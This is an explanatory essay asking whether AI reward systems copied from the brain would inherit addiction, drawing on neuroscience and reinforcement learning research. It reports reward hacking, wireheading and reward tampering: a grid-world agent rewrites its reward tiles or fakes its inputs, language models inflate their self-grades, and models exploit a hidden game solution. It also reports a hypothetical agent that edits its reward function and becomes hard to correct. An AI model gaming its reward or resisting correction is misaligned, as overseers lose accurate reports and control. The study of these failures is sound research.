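# Would AI reward systems modelled on the brain inherit human failures such as addiction?

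## What reward, pleasure and reward hacking mean

Many AI systems learn from reward. A program scores what they do, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Neuroscientists describe much of animal learning in similar terms. Food acts as a reward for a hungry animal, as does the company of friends, and the brain changes in ways that bring more of both. Some researchers propose to find out what the human brain rewards and give AI systems something similar, hoping that these systems would also acquire human compassion and respect for norms. But the same brain circuits also produce addiction. Whether an AI system with brain-like rewards would be prone to anything comparable depends on which of the brain's mechanisms it included and on what "reward" means, since the word covers several different things.

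One experiment shows that people can seek a drug without getting pleasure from it, so reward can't simply be pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes a study in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an intravenous infusion. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine so low that it produced no pleasure, no arousal and no detectable change in heart or circulation. The users reported that both buttons were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more often. Addiction outside the laboratory usually involves a craving that people notice, and many of them still enjoy the drug. But Robinson and Berridge suspect that a few get no significant pleasure from a drug they still want.

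### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program, a robot or, in models of the brain, an animal) repeatedly observes its situation, acts and receives a number. The reward function is the rule that produces the number, and the reward signal is the number it produces at a given moment. The agent's policy is its way of choosing an action in each situation, and learning means changing the policy to increase total reward. The total usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

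Most useful actions pay nothing at the moment of acting. Walking to the kitchen feeds nobody. Many agents therefore also learn a value function, an estimate *V*(*s*) of how much reward will follow from situation *s*. They correct the estimate with the reward prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V*(*s*′) is the value of the new situation and *V*(*s*) is the value of the old one. A positive δ means things went better than expected, so the agent raises its estimate of the old situation's value.

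Suppose a robot rolls down a corridor to a charger worth 10 points, with γ set to 1. On the first trip all its value estimates are zero, so reaching the charger produces an error of 10, and the estimate for the last stretch of corridor rises. Over later trips the increase spreads backwards. Eventually every stretch of corridor has an estimated value of 10, and reaching the charger produces an error of 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The robot still gets its full reward but learns nothing from it. The positive error now comes when the robot turns into the corridor. If someone removes the charger, the robot gets an error of −10 at the spot where the charger used to be.

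Actor-critic systems divide this work between two components. The actor holds the policy and picks actions, but never receives the reward itself. The critic holds the value function and computes the prediction error, which trains both components.

An agent that plans ahead relies even more on the critic. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that the kind of agent he describes cannot query its reward function about plans it has not tried. It can learn about the function only by seeing what rewards it gives, much as people find out whether they will enjoy a film a second time by watching it again. So the agent compares plans using learned estimates, which can differ from the rewards the function would actually give.

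### Reward, value, 'wanting' and pleasure

Byrnes gives an example of such a difference in *Reward Function Design*. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Taking the drug would produce a large reward, but the plan of taking it has a low learned value, and people act on the value. Some people also change their reward function so that it matches their values. For example, a person with alcoholism may take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

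Psychologists use 'wanting', in inverted commas, as a technical term for incentive salience, the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts on behaviour. This pull depends on dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, and differs from a considered estimate of value. Someone in recovery may correctly judge that another dose would ruin them and still feel the pull when they pass the corner where they used to buy drugs. According to the theory that Robinson and Berridge first proposed in 1993, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people over-react to drug cues, and the change lasts for months or years. 'Wanting' grows, while 'liking', the pleasure reaction as a person or animal consumes the reward, stays the same or declines. A more recent review, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, attributes 'liking' to different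 brain circuitry.

Some patients with Parkinson's disease show the split between wanting and liking with a prescribed medication. The medication raises dopamine activity, and a minority of patients come to crave it and take far more than their doctors prescribed. Robinson and Berridge report that these patients do not necessarily like the medication more than other patients do.

Byrnes thinks the relationship between pleasure and the brain's reward signal is complicated, and is wary of treating them as the same thing. An AI system's reward signal need not involve pleasure, because a number in a computer's memory can drive learning whether or not anything feels good. A standard actor-critic agent has a reward signal and learned values, but no separate component for 'wanting', because its policy and value estimates determine what it does. It therefore lacks at least one of the parts that Robinson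 and Berridge blame for addiction.

### Reward hacking

Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want from a system, so they reward something that stands in for it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term reward hacking for cases where optimising this stand-in, the proxy reward, leads to poor performance on the true reward. Write *J*(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

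*J*_proxy(π) < *J*_proxy(π′) and *J*_true(π) > *J*_true(π′).

In words: switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner cares equally about all three, each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen can't be hacked, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner ends up with one clean room instead of two. Small changes in the true values can also make a hack possible. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room can't be hacked. If the kitchen is worth 3, it can, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores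 higher than cleaning the kitchen on the proxy (2 against 1) but lower on the true reward (2.5 against 3).

Safe proxies are very rare. Across all possible policies, including those that choose at random, any pair of reward functions is hackable unless both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. This is a strict test, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a proxy fails if a harmful switch between policies exists, whether or not an agent would ever find it. Almost any human or animal drive would fail too. Hunger, for example, is a hackable proxy for good nutrition, yet most people still feed themselves. The important questions about a copy of the brain's rewards are how easily a capable agent would find the hacks and what would happen to the agent afterwards.

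### Wireheading

Some reward hacks exploit a badly chosen reward without tampering with the reward function or its inputs. For example, a boat in a racing game circles endlessly to collect power-ups and never finishes the course. The game counts the power-ups accurately, but its designers chose the wrong thing to count. In wireheading, another kind of reward hacking, the agent tampers with the reward signal, the function that computes it or that function's inputs. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to receive electrical stimulation through electrodes in their brains.

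In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and illustrate both in a small grid world. The agent's task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. In the first version, the agent can tamper with the function by using tiles that set the reward for each object. The best strategy for a standard agent is to set the rewards for rocks and diamonds both to +1 and then collect everything. In the second version, the rewards are fixed, but the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees. It fills its view with them, goes to the goal area and collects the maximum reward. The reward function still works as written, but the information it receives is false. Everitt and colleagues count people's use of brain electrodes and pleasure-giving drugs as tampering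 with the function, and virtual reality as tampering with its inputs.

The remedies differ too. Africa and Ting (2025) argue in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that a badly chosen reward should be replaced with a better one, whereas wireheading requires a design in which the agent has no control over its reward signal. They also give a short proof of why the incentive to tamper is so general. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, honest work earns at most *r* per step, with *r* below 1, and some tampering action, available in every situation, always earns 1. Then tampering beats honest work by at least 1 − *r* in every situation, however much weight the agent gives to future rewards.

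Africa and Ting then trained two small language models to do a task and grade their own answers, with the grade as the reward. On summarisation, Llama-3.1-8B ended up with a reward of about 0.95 but an accuracy of only about 0.05. Its accuracy reached about 0.20 when an outside measure set the reward. Mistral-7B also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but still got about three quarters of the sums right. Neither the proof nor the experiment involves craving or pleasure, because an agent can wirehead simply when tampering yields the most reward.

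For that reason, the word "addictive" needs some caution in AI research. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that "hacking is addictive". In its experiment, language models played runs of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with the solution hidden where a model could find it. Three of the five models discovered the trick, often only after several games, and once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. But the models kept a memory of earlier games within each run, and one would expect any competent system seeking a high score to repeat a trick that still worked. Stronger evidence of something like addiction would be a model that kept returning to the trick after it had stopped raising its score, or against its own stated aims.

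### Whose purpose counts

Calling something a hack assumes that it defeats a purpose. Everitt and colleagues point out that identifying tampering requires knowing more than the agent and its environment. One must also know which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which conditions the user intended to hold. A machine's designer can be asked about this, but nobody designed the brain, so anyone who says that people hack their reward systems has to choose a standard.

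Reproductive fitness is the usual standard for judging whether people hack their own rewards. Sexual desire led our ancestors to have children, and contraception lets people satisfy the desire without having any. By this standard, using contraception is a clear and very common hack. An essay in Discover magazine lists contraception, adoption and vows of celibacy as evidence that the theory of the brain as a fitness maximiser is "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong". In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that people who pursue their own objectives can do very badly by evolution's objective, for instance when they decide not to have children. They offer this only as an "evocative analogy", which seems right, since natural selection has no intentions for people to violate.

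Contraception no longer counts as a failure if we judge it by the person's own considered goals, since a couple who want sex but not a baby are getting what they want. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) goes further and treats the ability to question inborn desires, and to build cultures with higher ends than spreading genes, as valuable.

Heavy cocaine use that crowds out food, work and family reduces evolutionary fitness, and for someone who sincerely wants to quit and can't, it also defeats their own goals. An occasional user who can stop, and who is happy with the habit on reflection, may not be defeating any goal of their own. The chemistry is much the same in both people, so we can't tell from the chemistry alone which of them has a problem.

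An AI designer's intent can also conflict with the agent's own goals. For a drinker, taking disulfiram, which makes alcohol unpleasant, is admirable self-control. Byrnes asks his readers to consider it from the position of a programmer who wrote the reward function and now has an agent that edits that function whenever it disagrees. Such an agent might well avoid every drug-like temptation and still be hard to predict or correct. Resistance to addiction and obedience to a designer are separate properties, and a copy of the human reward system could have either without the other.

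### What "modelled on the brain" could mean

Proposals to build AI on the model of the brain differ in what they would copy, and the answer to whether addiction would come along may differ with it. There are at least four possibilities:

- The learning rule, meaning prediction errors, value functions and something like an actor and a critic. AI systems already use much of this. Byrnes complains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers who work between neuroscience and AI study this part almost exclusively, and neglect the reward function itself.
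- The mechanism of 'wanting', including the way cues trigger it and the way repeated drug use can strengthen it for years. An engineer would have to add this deliberately, or find that training had produced something equivalent.
- The innate drives, such as hunger, pain and the social instincts, which Byrnes locates mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Homeostatic rewards, which pay for reducing a need and fall off as the need is met, are a simple version, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) examines whether agents wirehead them.
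- Objectives that researchers infer from data on human behaviour or brain activity. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from what an agent does to a reward function that would explain it. The result depends heavily on the data. A researcher with only the button presses from the cocaine experiment would conclude that the users valued the drug, while one who interviewed them would hear that both buttons were worthless.

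## Proposals to copy the brain's reward functions into AI

In November 2024 a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers posted a long roadmap of ways in which brain research could make AI safer. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay in The Transmitter by one of them, summarises it. People can usually tell what an instruction means, cope with unfamiliar situations and balance several rewards at once, and engineers might learn from how brains do these things. The essay recommends copying only the useful parts, and does not assume that everything about humans is safe.

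The roadmap proposes to work out which objectives the brain learns from and copy the good ones into AI. An objective is any quantity that training pushes up or down, and a reward function is one kind. The roadmap's example of what this might prevent is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. An agent with social drives would have a motive to avoid causing so much suffering. If its rewards were homeostatic, the agent would get less and less reward from each further paperclip and would presumably stop.

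Developers would screen the drives before copying them, and discard any that lead to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. Addiction would be hard to screen out this way, because people become addicted through drives and learning mechanisms that are useful for other things, not through an inborn drive to take cocaine. A developer could inspect each drive separately, approve them all and still end up with an agent prone to something similar.

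### Finding out what the brain rewards

One way to look for the brain's objectives is to train artificial neural networks on different tasks and compare their internal activity with brain recordings. If a network trained to recognise objects matches the visual cortex better than other networks do, the visual cortex may learn from a similar objective. These comparisons have taught neuroscientists a lot, but they are a poor way to tell objectives apart. On nine sets of visual data, the match between networks and brains hardly improved in six years. The roadmap also cites a study of networks trained either to predict the next word or to translate German into English. Both kinds were equally good at predicting brain activity in people listening to podcasts, although the listeners spoke only English and presumably weren't translating.

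Dopamine offers a more direct route to the reward function. Many dopamine neurons appear to signal the reward prediction error δ, so a researcher who could record δ and also knew the animal's value estimates could rearrange the equation for it:

*r* = δ + *V*(*s*) − γ*V*(*s*′)

If a mouse expects nothing and a drop of juice produces a prediction error of 3, the juice was worth 3. If a tone had already led the mouse to expect 3, the same juice would produce an error of 0, and a researcher would need to know about the expectation to work out that the juice was still worth 3. But expectations are hidden in the brain, and dopamine neurons carry a mixture of signals that varies with the animal's internal state. The roadmap suggests combining recordings of these neurons with inverse reinforcement learning, though it is unclear how well that would work.

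Researchers could also catalogue drives that evolved long ago and that many species share. They could then code these drives into agents by hand, or simulate agents that have them.

Sarma and Hay, whose proposal the roadmap discusses, also start from what we share with other animals. They divide human values into mammalian values, the contribution of human cognition, and the products of social and cultural evolution. Understanding these parts separately might let developers build AI systems with values compatible with ours without copying every human bias. The approach is less promising as protection against addiction, because the mammalian part already includes the circuits that can make a rat press a lever for brain stimulation. Some of what protects people, such as the foresight to take disulfiram before a party, comes from human cognition and culture. An AI system with only the mammalian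 part could be more vulnerable than we are, unless its own ability to plan compensated.

The brain's reward function is also messier than those in reinforcement learning textbooks. It has separate components for food, water, sleep, sex, affection and more, and it changes with age and social setting. Many of its rewards are homeostatic, meaning they shrink as a need is met, but some shrink more completely than others. Water stops being rewarding once thirst is gone, perhaps because the body can't store it effectively. Food never quite stops being rewarding, because the body can store fat. Some researchers blame this for the obesity epidemic, now that very tasty food is easy to get.

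A faithful copy of food reward would presumably have the same weakness. Food reward is also one of the parts researchers understand best, partly because its pathways are a target for obesity treatments. The roadmap describes the drives behind affection, parental care and social recognition as poorly understood. Safety researchers most want to copy these drives, but a team working from current knowledge would be able to copy hunger long before kindness.

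### Many specific rewards

Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, expects so many components because he thinks evolution built many highly specific cost functions into the brain. A cost function is a quantity that learning reduces, and these ones train different parts of the cortex in what the animal needs to learn. He proposed this in 2016, as he recalls in an essay for Asterisk. AI researchers have mostly preferred simple, general cost functions, such as the error in predicting the next word.

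He argues that an animal can't learn much from a reward for surviving or reproducing, because the signal comes only once it has died or failed to mate. Animals therefore had to evolve rewards that come earlier. Food and warmth are rewarding, and so are play and exploration, although their benefits come only later. Beavers may get a reward for picking up sticks. Humans, who have to learn language and social skills, are especially attentive to faces and voices from the start.

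This idea might also explain how a genome of about three gigabytes can specify a brain. In the December 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up little space. If that is right, the program to copy is fairly short. But leaving out a few lines could matter a lot, and so could running them in the wrong order, since Marblestone thinks different objectives switch on at different stages of development.

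The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) describes this arrangement as attractive for AI safety because a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. Addiction is an awkward example of such control, since a want can keep driving the behaviour of a person who strongly wishes to be rid of it.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes has a detailed theory of how simple innate wants could control a large learning system. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026, divides the brain according to whether each part learns from scratch. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are random and useless early in life and improve with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus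 and brainstem, contains innate rules. When the body is short of food, for example, these rules produce a feeling of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce fertility and dull pain.

The steering subsystem has its own sensory circuits. A mouse runs away from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. This reflex relies on innate circuits in the brainstem that detect certain shapes and movements. Evolution could not have attached it to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own way of representing what the animal sees, and the genome does not determine in advance which neurons will respond to birds.

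More sophisticated motives are harder to explain. Marblestone imagines his embarrassment if the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly on a podcast. No innate circuit contains the concept of a podcast or of Yann LeCun, yet thinking about LeCun's disapproval produces shame, which presumably does have an innate basis.

Byrnes's answer is that the learning subsystem contains "thought assessors", circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Marblestone explains them to Patel with the example of a spider:

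1. Something small and dark skitters towards a person. Innate circuits detect it, make the person flinch and contribute a negative reward.
2. A thought assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem. It adjusts its connections so that the activity just before the flinch would have predicted the flinch.
3. Connections from neurons that help with the prediction survive, and the others weaken. The assessor comes to depend on the neurons that represent spiders, wherever in the cortex these happen to be.
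4. The same neurons respond to the word "spider". When someone says that there is a spider on the person's back, the assessor predicts a flinch and the steering subsystem reacts, although its own senses have detected nothing.

There may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, for reactions such as laughing, crying and getting goosebumps. One predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, so it works much like a value function. The steering subsystem can also use the assessors' predictions to compute rewards, which would allow an imagined event to produce a real reward or punishment. Byrnes thinks our sympathy for others and our desire for their approval depend on such rewards.

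On this theory, a developer who copied only the innate circuits would not get human motives. The AI system would also need the assessors, and experiences that taught them roughly what a human childhood teaches. Even a copy with working assessors could go wrong. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that addiction, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression can be seen as cases where the brain's evaluation machinery gets stuck or miscalibrated. He doesn't develop the idea, but if learned predictions help determine reward, a wrong prediction could in principle produce the very reward that keeps it in place, in the brain or in the copy.

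### The evidence for the theory

Some of the evidence comes from counting cell types. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if these regions contain most of the innate rules. An innate circuit needs cells with distinctive molecules on them so that the right ones connect without learning, whereas a learning network can repeat a few cell types many times. But these regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, so they might need many specialised cell types even if Byrnes were wrong about rewards.

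Songbirds provide better evidence that something an animal has learned can determine its rewards. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons become more active when a note comes out closer to the memorised song than expected, and less active when it comes out worse. The bird gets no outside reward for singing well, so its brain must be computing this signal from its own memory. The signal largely disappears when the bird sings to a potential mate, presumably because that is a bad time to practise.

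Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, where flies learn associations. This fits the idea of many separate teaching signals, each training its own predictor. It does not show that humans have a thought assessor for shame, or that the steering subsystem uses one as Byrnes describes.

Evidence for innate social drives is easier to find. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and push the animal to seek company. Byrnes writes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting. If human drives are similarly separate, the roadmap's plan to keep some and discard others is more realistic.

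Byrnes argues that every human motive, including the desire for justice, comes ultimately from the steering subsystem. He compares the brain to MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. This is a good argument that a learner of this kind needs some reward, but it doesn't show that all of the brain's rewards come from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes acknowledges that many evolutionary psychologists, such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, would probably reject his premise that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right, some human motives may depend on innate features of the cortex, and a copy of the steering subsystem would miss them.

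Marblestone is enthusiastic about the theory but calls it "very speculative". He thinks testing it properly would take enormous brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Byrnes has told readers to discard his conclusions about AI safety if his neuroscience turns out to be wrong.

### Whether anyone will build such a system

Byrnes does not expect AI developers to copy human drives unless someone persuades them to. In *Two subsystems*, he argues that an AI able to do everything human intelligence can (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) would probably need an innate drive for curiosity, at least early in training, but could do without kindness, hunger or pain. He cites high-functioning sociopaths, who can be very capable even though they seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. The easiest path for developers would be to imitate the brain's learning subsystem, add curiosity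 and then reward whatever they want done, such as increasing a bank balance.

An agent like that wouldn't inherit overeating, because it would have no reward for food. It could still inherit problems from the way the brain learns, and it would also have new ones. Byrnes expects the bank-balance reward to work well until the agent becomes capable enough to borrow money or hack the bank's website.

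All of this assumes that developers will build brain-like agents. Today's leading systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn mostly by predicting human text and then get further training with rewards. Byrnes wrote in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that he belongs to a small group who expect the field to return to reinforcement learning agents. He includes LeCun and the reinforcement learning researchers Rich Sutton and David Silver in this group. They don't all want to imitate the brain closely, but each thinks something important is missing from LLMs. LeCun repeated the point in April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

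Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that LeCun's company AMI Labs and Silver's company Ineffable Intelligence have each raised more than a billion dollars. Even Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Other researchers think that larger LLMs will be enough to reach AGI. Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that if they are right, we can learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's model of the brain.

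Byrnes supports his side with claims about what LLMs cannot do, some of which have held up better than others. In 2025 he wrote that humans can found and run companies and LLMs can't. In early 2026 he made the test more specific, requiring an LLM to found a company and build it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. He said that LLMs fell "wildly, comically short" of this. As of late 2026, it is too soon to know whether an LLM could pass, because the test takes several years, but LLMs can now carry out many long and complicated tasks without supervision.

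He also says that a person learns to drive in a week or so, while teaching an AI to drive took 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters replied that a learner driver has already spent years watching cars and moving around, and that engineers designed the roads for human eyes. Those advantages could explain much of the difference without any special reward function.

Byrnes's most careful argument concerns learning on the job. The weights of an LLM, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after training. New information goes into its context window, the text it can use while working. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, from March 2026, he argues that adding information to the context window can't replace years of learning. In the discussion below the post, he imagines training an LLM on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra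 textbooks. He predicts that it could not build on what it read. Each word it writes comes from one pass through a fixed number of layers, which he thinks is too few steps to go from nothing to matrices and then to the ideas that depend on them. Writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to make sense of the notes from scratch.

One critic replied that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, so that later passes could use ideas worked out in earlier ones. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. Another reader pointed to methods that quickly turn a document into changes to an LLM's weights, which would avoid the problem of fixed weights. Byrnes replied that these methods aren't what he calls "real" continual learning. He also says he is not arguing in the post that LLMs can't reach superintelligence.

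In the same discussion he remarked that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. Five months later, OpenAI announced AI solutions to ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, by the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), describes one as among the most important unsolved problems in group theory, and another as a problem he hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. Gowers still thought that LLMs fell short of the best humans in some aspects of mathematics. He expected his account to date quickly, and more major results have followed.

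It is therefore no longer plausible that LLMs are useful only for problems people already know how to solve. Byrnes's narrower claim, that LLMs can't spend years building a whole new field of knowledge without changing their weights, remains untested. In *My AGI safety research* (4 December 2026), Byrnes repeated that the brain's main learning algorithm is different from LLMs and more powerful.

Even if he is right, brain-like AI need not be far away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes a rough estimate using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *T* years has an even chance of lasting another *T*. The chance that it ends within *t* years is then *t*/(*T* + *t*). The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important successor within three years is 3/12, or 25%. This calculation uses only the transformer's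 age, and a successor might not resemble the brain. Byrnes estimates that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, or maybe more or maybe less.

Marblestone told Transformer that an approach based on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". LLMs pick up something like ordinary human values from their training text, and developers can then adjust those values. An agent that learned only from its own experience would have no such starting point, so its values would depend much more heavily on whether developers got the reward function right.

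## Dopamine as a learning signal, and how drugs corrupt it

When Wolfram Schultz and other neuroscientists recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys in the 1980s, they expected signals that control movement, because a shortage of dopamine causes the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. But when a monkey reached for a piece of apple, the neurons fired after the movement, too late to have caused it. The neuroscientist Ali Mohebi tells this story in *Vijay Namboodiri and Ali Mohebi on the evolving story of dopamine's role* (Middlebrooks, 2024). The leading explanation, which came from computer science, is that short bursts of dopamine carry the reward prediction error, the δ that reinforcement learning programs use to correct their value estimates. If so, a drug that raises dopamine can make the brain learn as if things had gone better than they did.

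### Three firing patterns

After each step, a learner corrects its old estimate *V*(*s*) by adding a fraction of the error δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*). This fraction is the learning rate. The robot that learned its way to a charger got a positive error when it first found the charger, later a positive error only on entering the corridor, and a negative one when the charger had gone. Dopamine neurons roughly match all three when an animal learns that a tone comes before a drop of juice:

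- Juice arrives without warning. The neurons fire a burst.
- The animal has learned that the tone means juice. The neurons now fire a burst at the tone and hardly respond to the juice.
- The tone sounds and no juice follows. The neurons fire less than they do at rest.

Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked these recordings to the equation in 1997. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) reports that researchers have since seen the shift from reward to cue in monkeys, in rats, and in mouse neurons confirmed to be dopamine neurons. The third pattern fits the equation least well, because firing drops much less after a missing reward than it rises after an unexpected one.

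Recordings can't show that the bursts cause learning. Better evidence comes from blocking, an effect the psychologist Leon Kamin described in the 1960s. If a tone already predicts food and a light is then presented with it, an animal learns little about the light. The light is repeatedly paired with the food, but the food is never a surprise, so δ is zero and there is nothing to learn from.

In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used blocking to test dopamine's role in learning directly. They taught rats that a tone predicted sugar, then added a light. While the rats consumed the sugar they fully expected, the experimenters used laser pulses to make their dopamine neurons fire. This created a prediction error where there should have been none. Later, when the light came on alone, these rats went to the place where the sugar used to arrive. Rats that had received the same stimulation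 at other times mostly ignored the light. Stimulating the neurons when an expected reward failed to appear also slowed the rats' unlearning.

### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Cocaine can give its users false prediction errors, as a laser did for the rats in Steinberg's experiment. The drug blocks the process that clears dopamine after it is released. Amphetamine increases dopamine release, and nicotine and opiates raise dopamine indirectly. All of these drugs can raise dopamine whether or not the reward was a surprise.

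Keiflin and Janak compare measurements of dopamine in rats that worked for food and rats that worked for cocaine. In both groups, a cue for the reward came to trigger dopamine release. Food triggered less dopamine as the rats learned to expect it, but cocaine kept triggering a delayed, long-lasting series of dopamine pulses, however well the rats predicted it.

The neuroscientist David Redish had already worked out what this might do to a learner. In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, changed the equation for the error to

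δ = max(γ^*d*(*R* + *V*(*s*′)) − *V*(*s*) + *D*, *D*)

*R* is the ordinary reward from taking the drug, *d* is the time the agent spends in the old situation before moving on, and *D* is the surge of dopamine that the drug's chemistry produces. Without a drug, *D* is zero and the model uses the ordinary error. With a drug, the error can never fall below *D*.

This example uses a learning rate of 0.1, *R* = 1 and *D* = 0.5, and ignores discounting and anything that happens after the drug. On the first visit *V* is 0, so the error is 1.5 and the value rises to 0.15. By the tenth visit it is 0.98, and on the eleventh it passes 1, the value of the ordinary reward. A normal learner would now stop raising its estimate or correct it downwards. But this agent's error stays at 0.5, so the value rises by 0.05 on every further visit, without limit.

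The table compares this agent with two that receive ordinary rewards:

| Visits | Ordinary reward of 1 | Ordinary reward of 1.5 | Drug with *R* = 1, *D* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50.48 |

For the first ten visits, the drug affects the agent's estimate exactly as a reward of 1.5 would. They differ only once the estimate is high enough to need correcting. A larger reward makes the estimate settle at a higher level, but the drug keeps it from settling.

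The equation takes the maximum of "ordinary error plus *D*" and "*D*", which is the same as replacing any negative ordinary error with zero and then adding *D*. In the model, the drug therefore adds a surge and removes the signal that an outcome was worse than expected.

Redish's own simulations used a much smaller surge, with *D* = 0.025 and *R* = 1, but agents choosing between the drug and another reward still chose the drug more often with experience. They chose the alternative if it was large enough, which fits the partial success of treatments that pay cocaine users in vouchers for staying off the drug. When Redish increased the penalty for each choice, the agents cut back on the drug about half as steeply as on natural rewards.

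In this model, someone could start using a drug because it is rewarding and later use it compulsively, without any change in how strongly the brain reacts to the drug. The agent also comes to choose smaller rewards over larger ones. In the economists' theory of "rational addiction", by contrast, users correctly maximise their own satisfaction but care too little about the future to quit.

### Testing the model

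The model predicted that experienced users would show two surges of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. Paul Phillips and colleagues had already seen both in rats trained to associate a light and sound with cocaine. In 2009 Brandon Aragona and colleagues confirmed that there were two surges, but found them in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) reports that the surge at the cue appeared in the core and the surge at the drug in the outer shell. A single δ broadcast to the whole brain would not separate the surges in this way.

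A more demanding prediction was that blocking should fail with drugs. If a drug always produces a positive error, an animal should learn about a second cue even when the first already predicts the drug perfectly. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine. One group first learned to associate a tone with the cocaine, while the other received cocaine without the tone. Both groups then received cocaine with the tone and a light together. Only the group trained without the tone learned to value the light. In the other group, the tone had blocked learning about the light, as it would have with food.

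In another experiment, in 2010, Katherine Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. Redish's model predicts that the remaining lever will keep gaining value, because even a small dose adds a surge of dopamine. A rat that simply compared the new dose with the old one would value the lever less. The results didn't fit the model's prediction.

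The best evidence for his side comes from nicotine. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argued that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine leaves dopamine in place for longer but tends to quieten the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine makes them fire in bursts. (This is disputable, since Keiflin and Janak cite a study in which cocaine increased bursts in awake rats.) Jaffe and Pham's team gave 134 rats either food or nicotine, first with one cue and then with two. Finally, the rats could press a lever that switched on a cue but delivered no food or drug. A rat with no interest in the cue would make about 50% of its presses on that lever.

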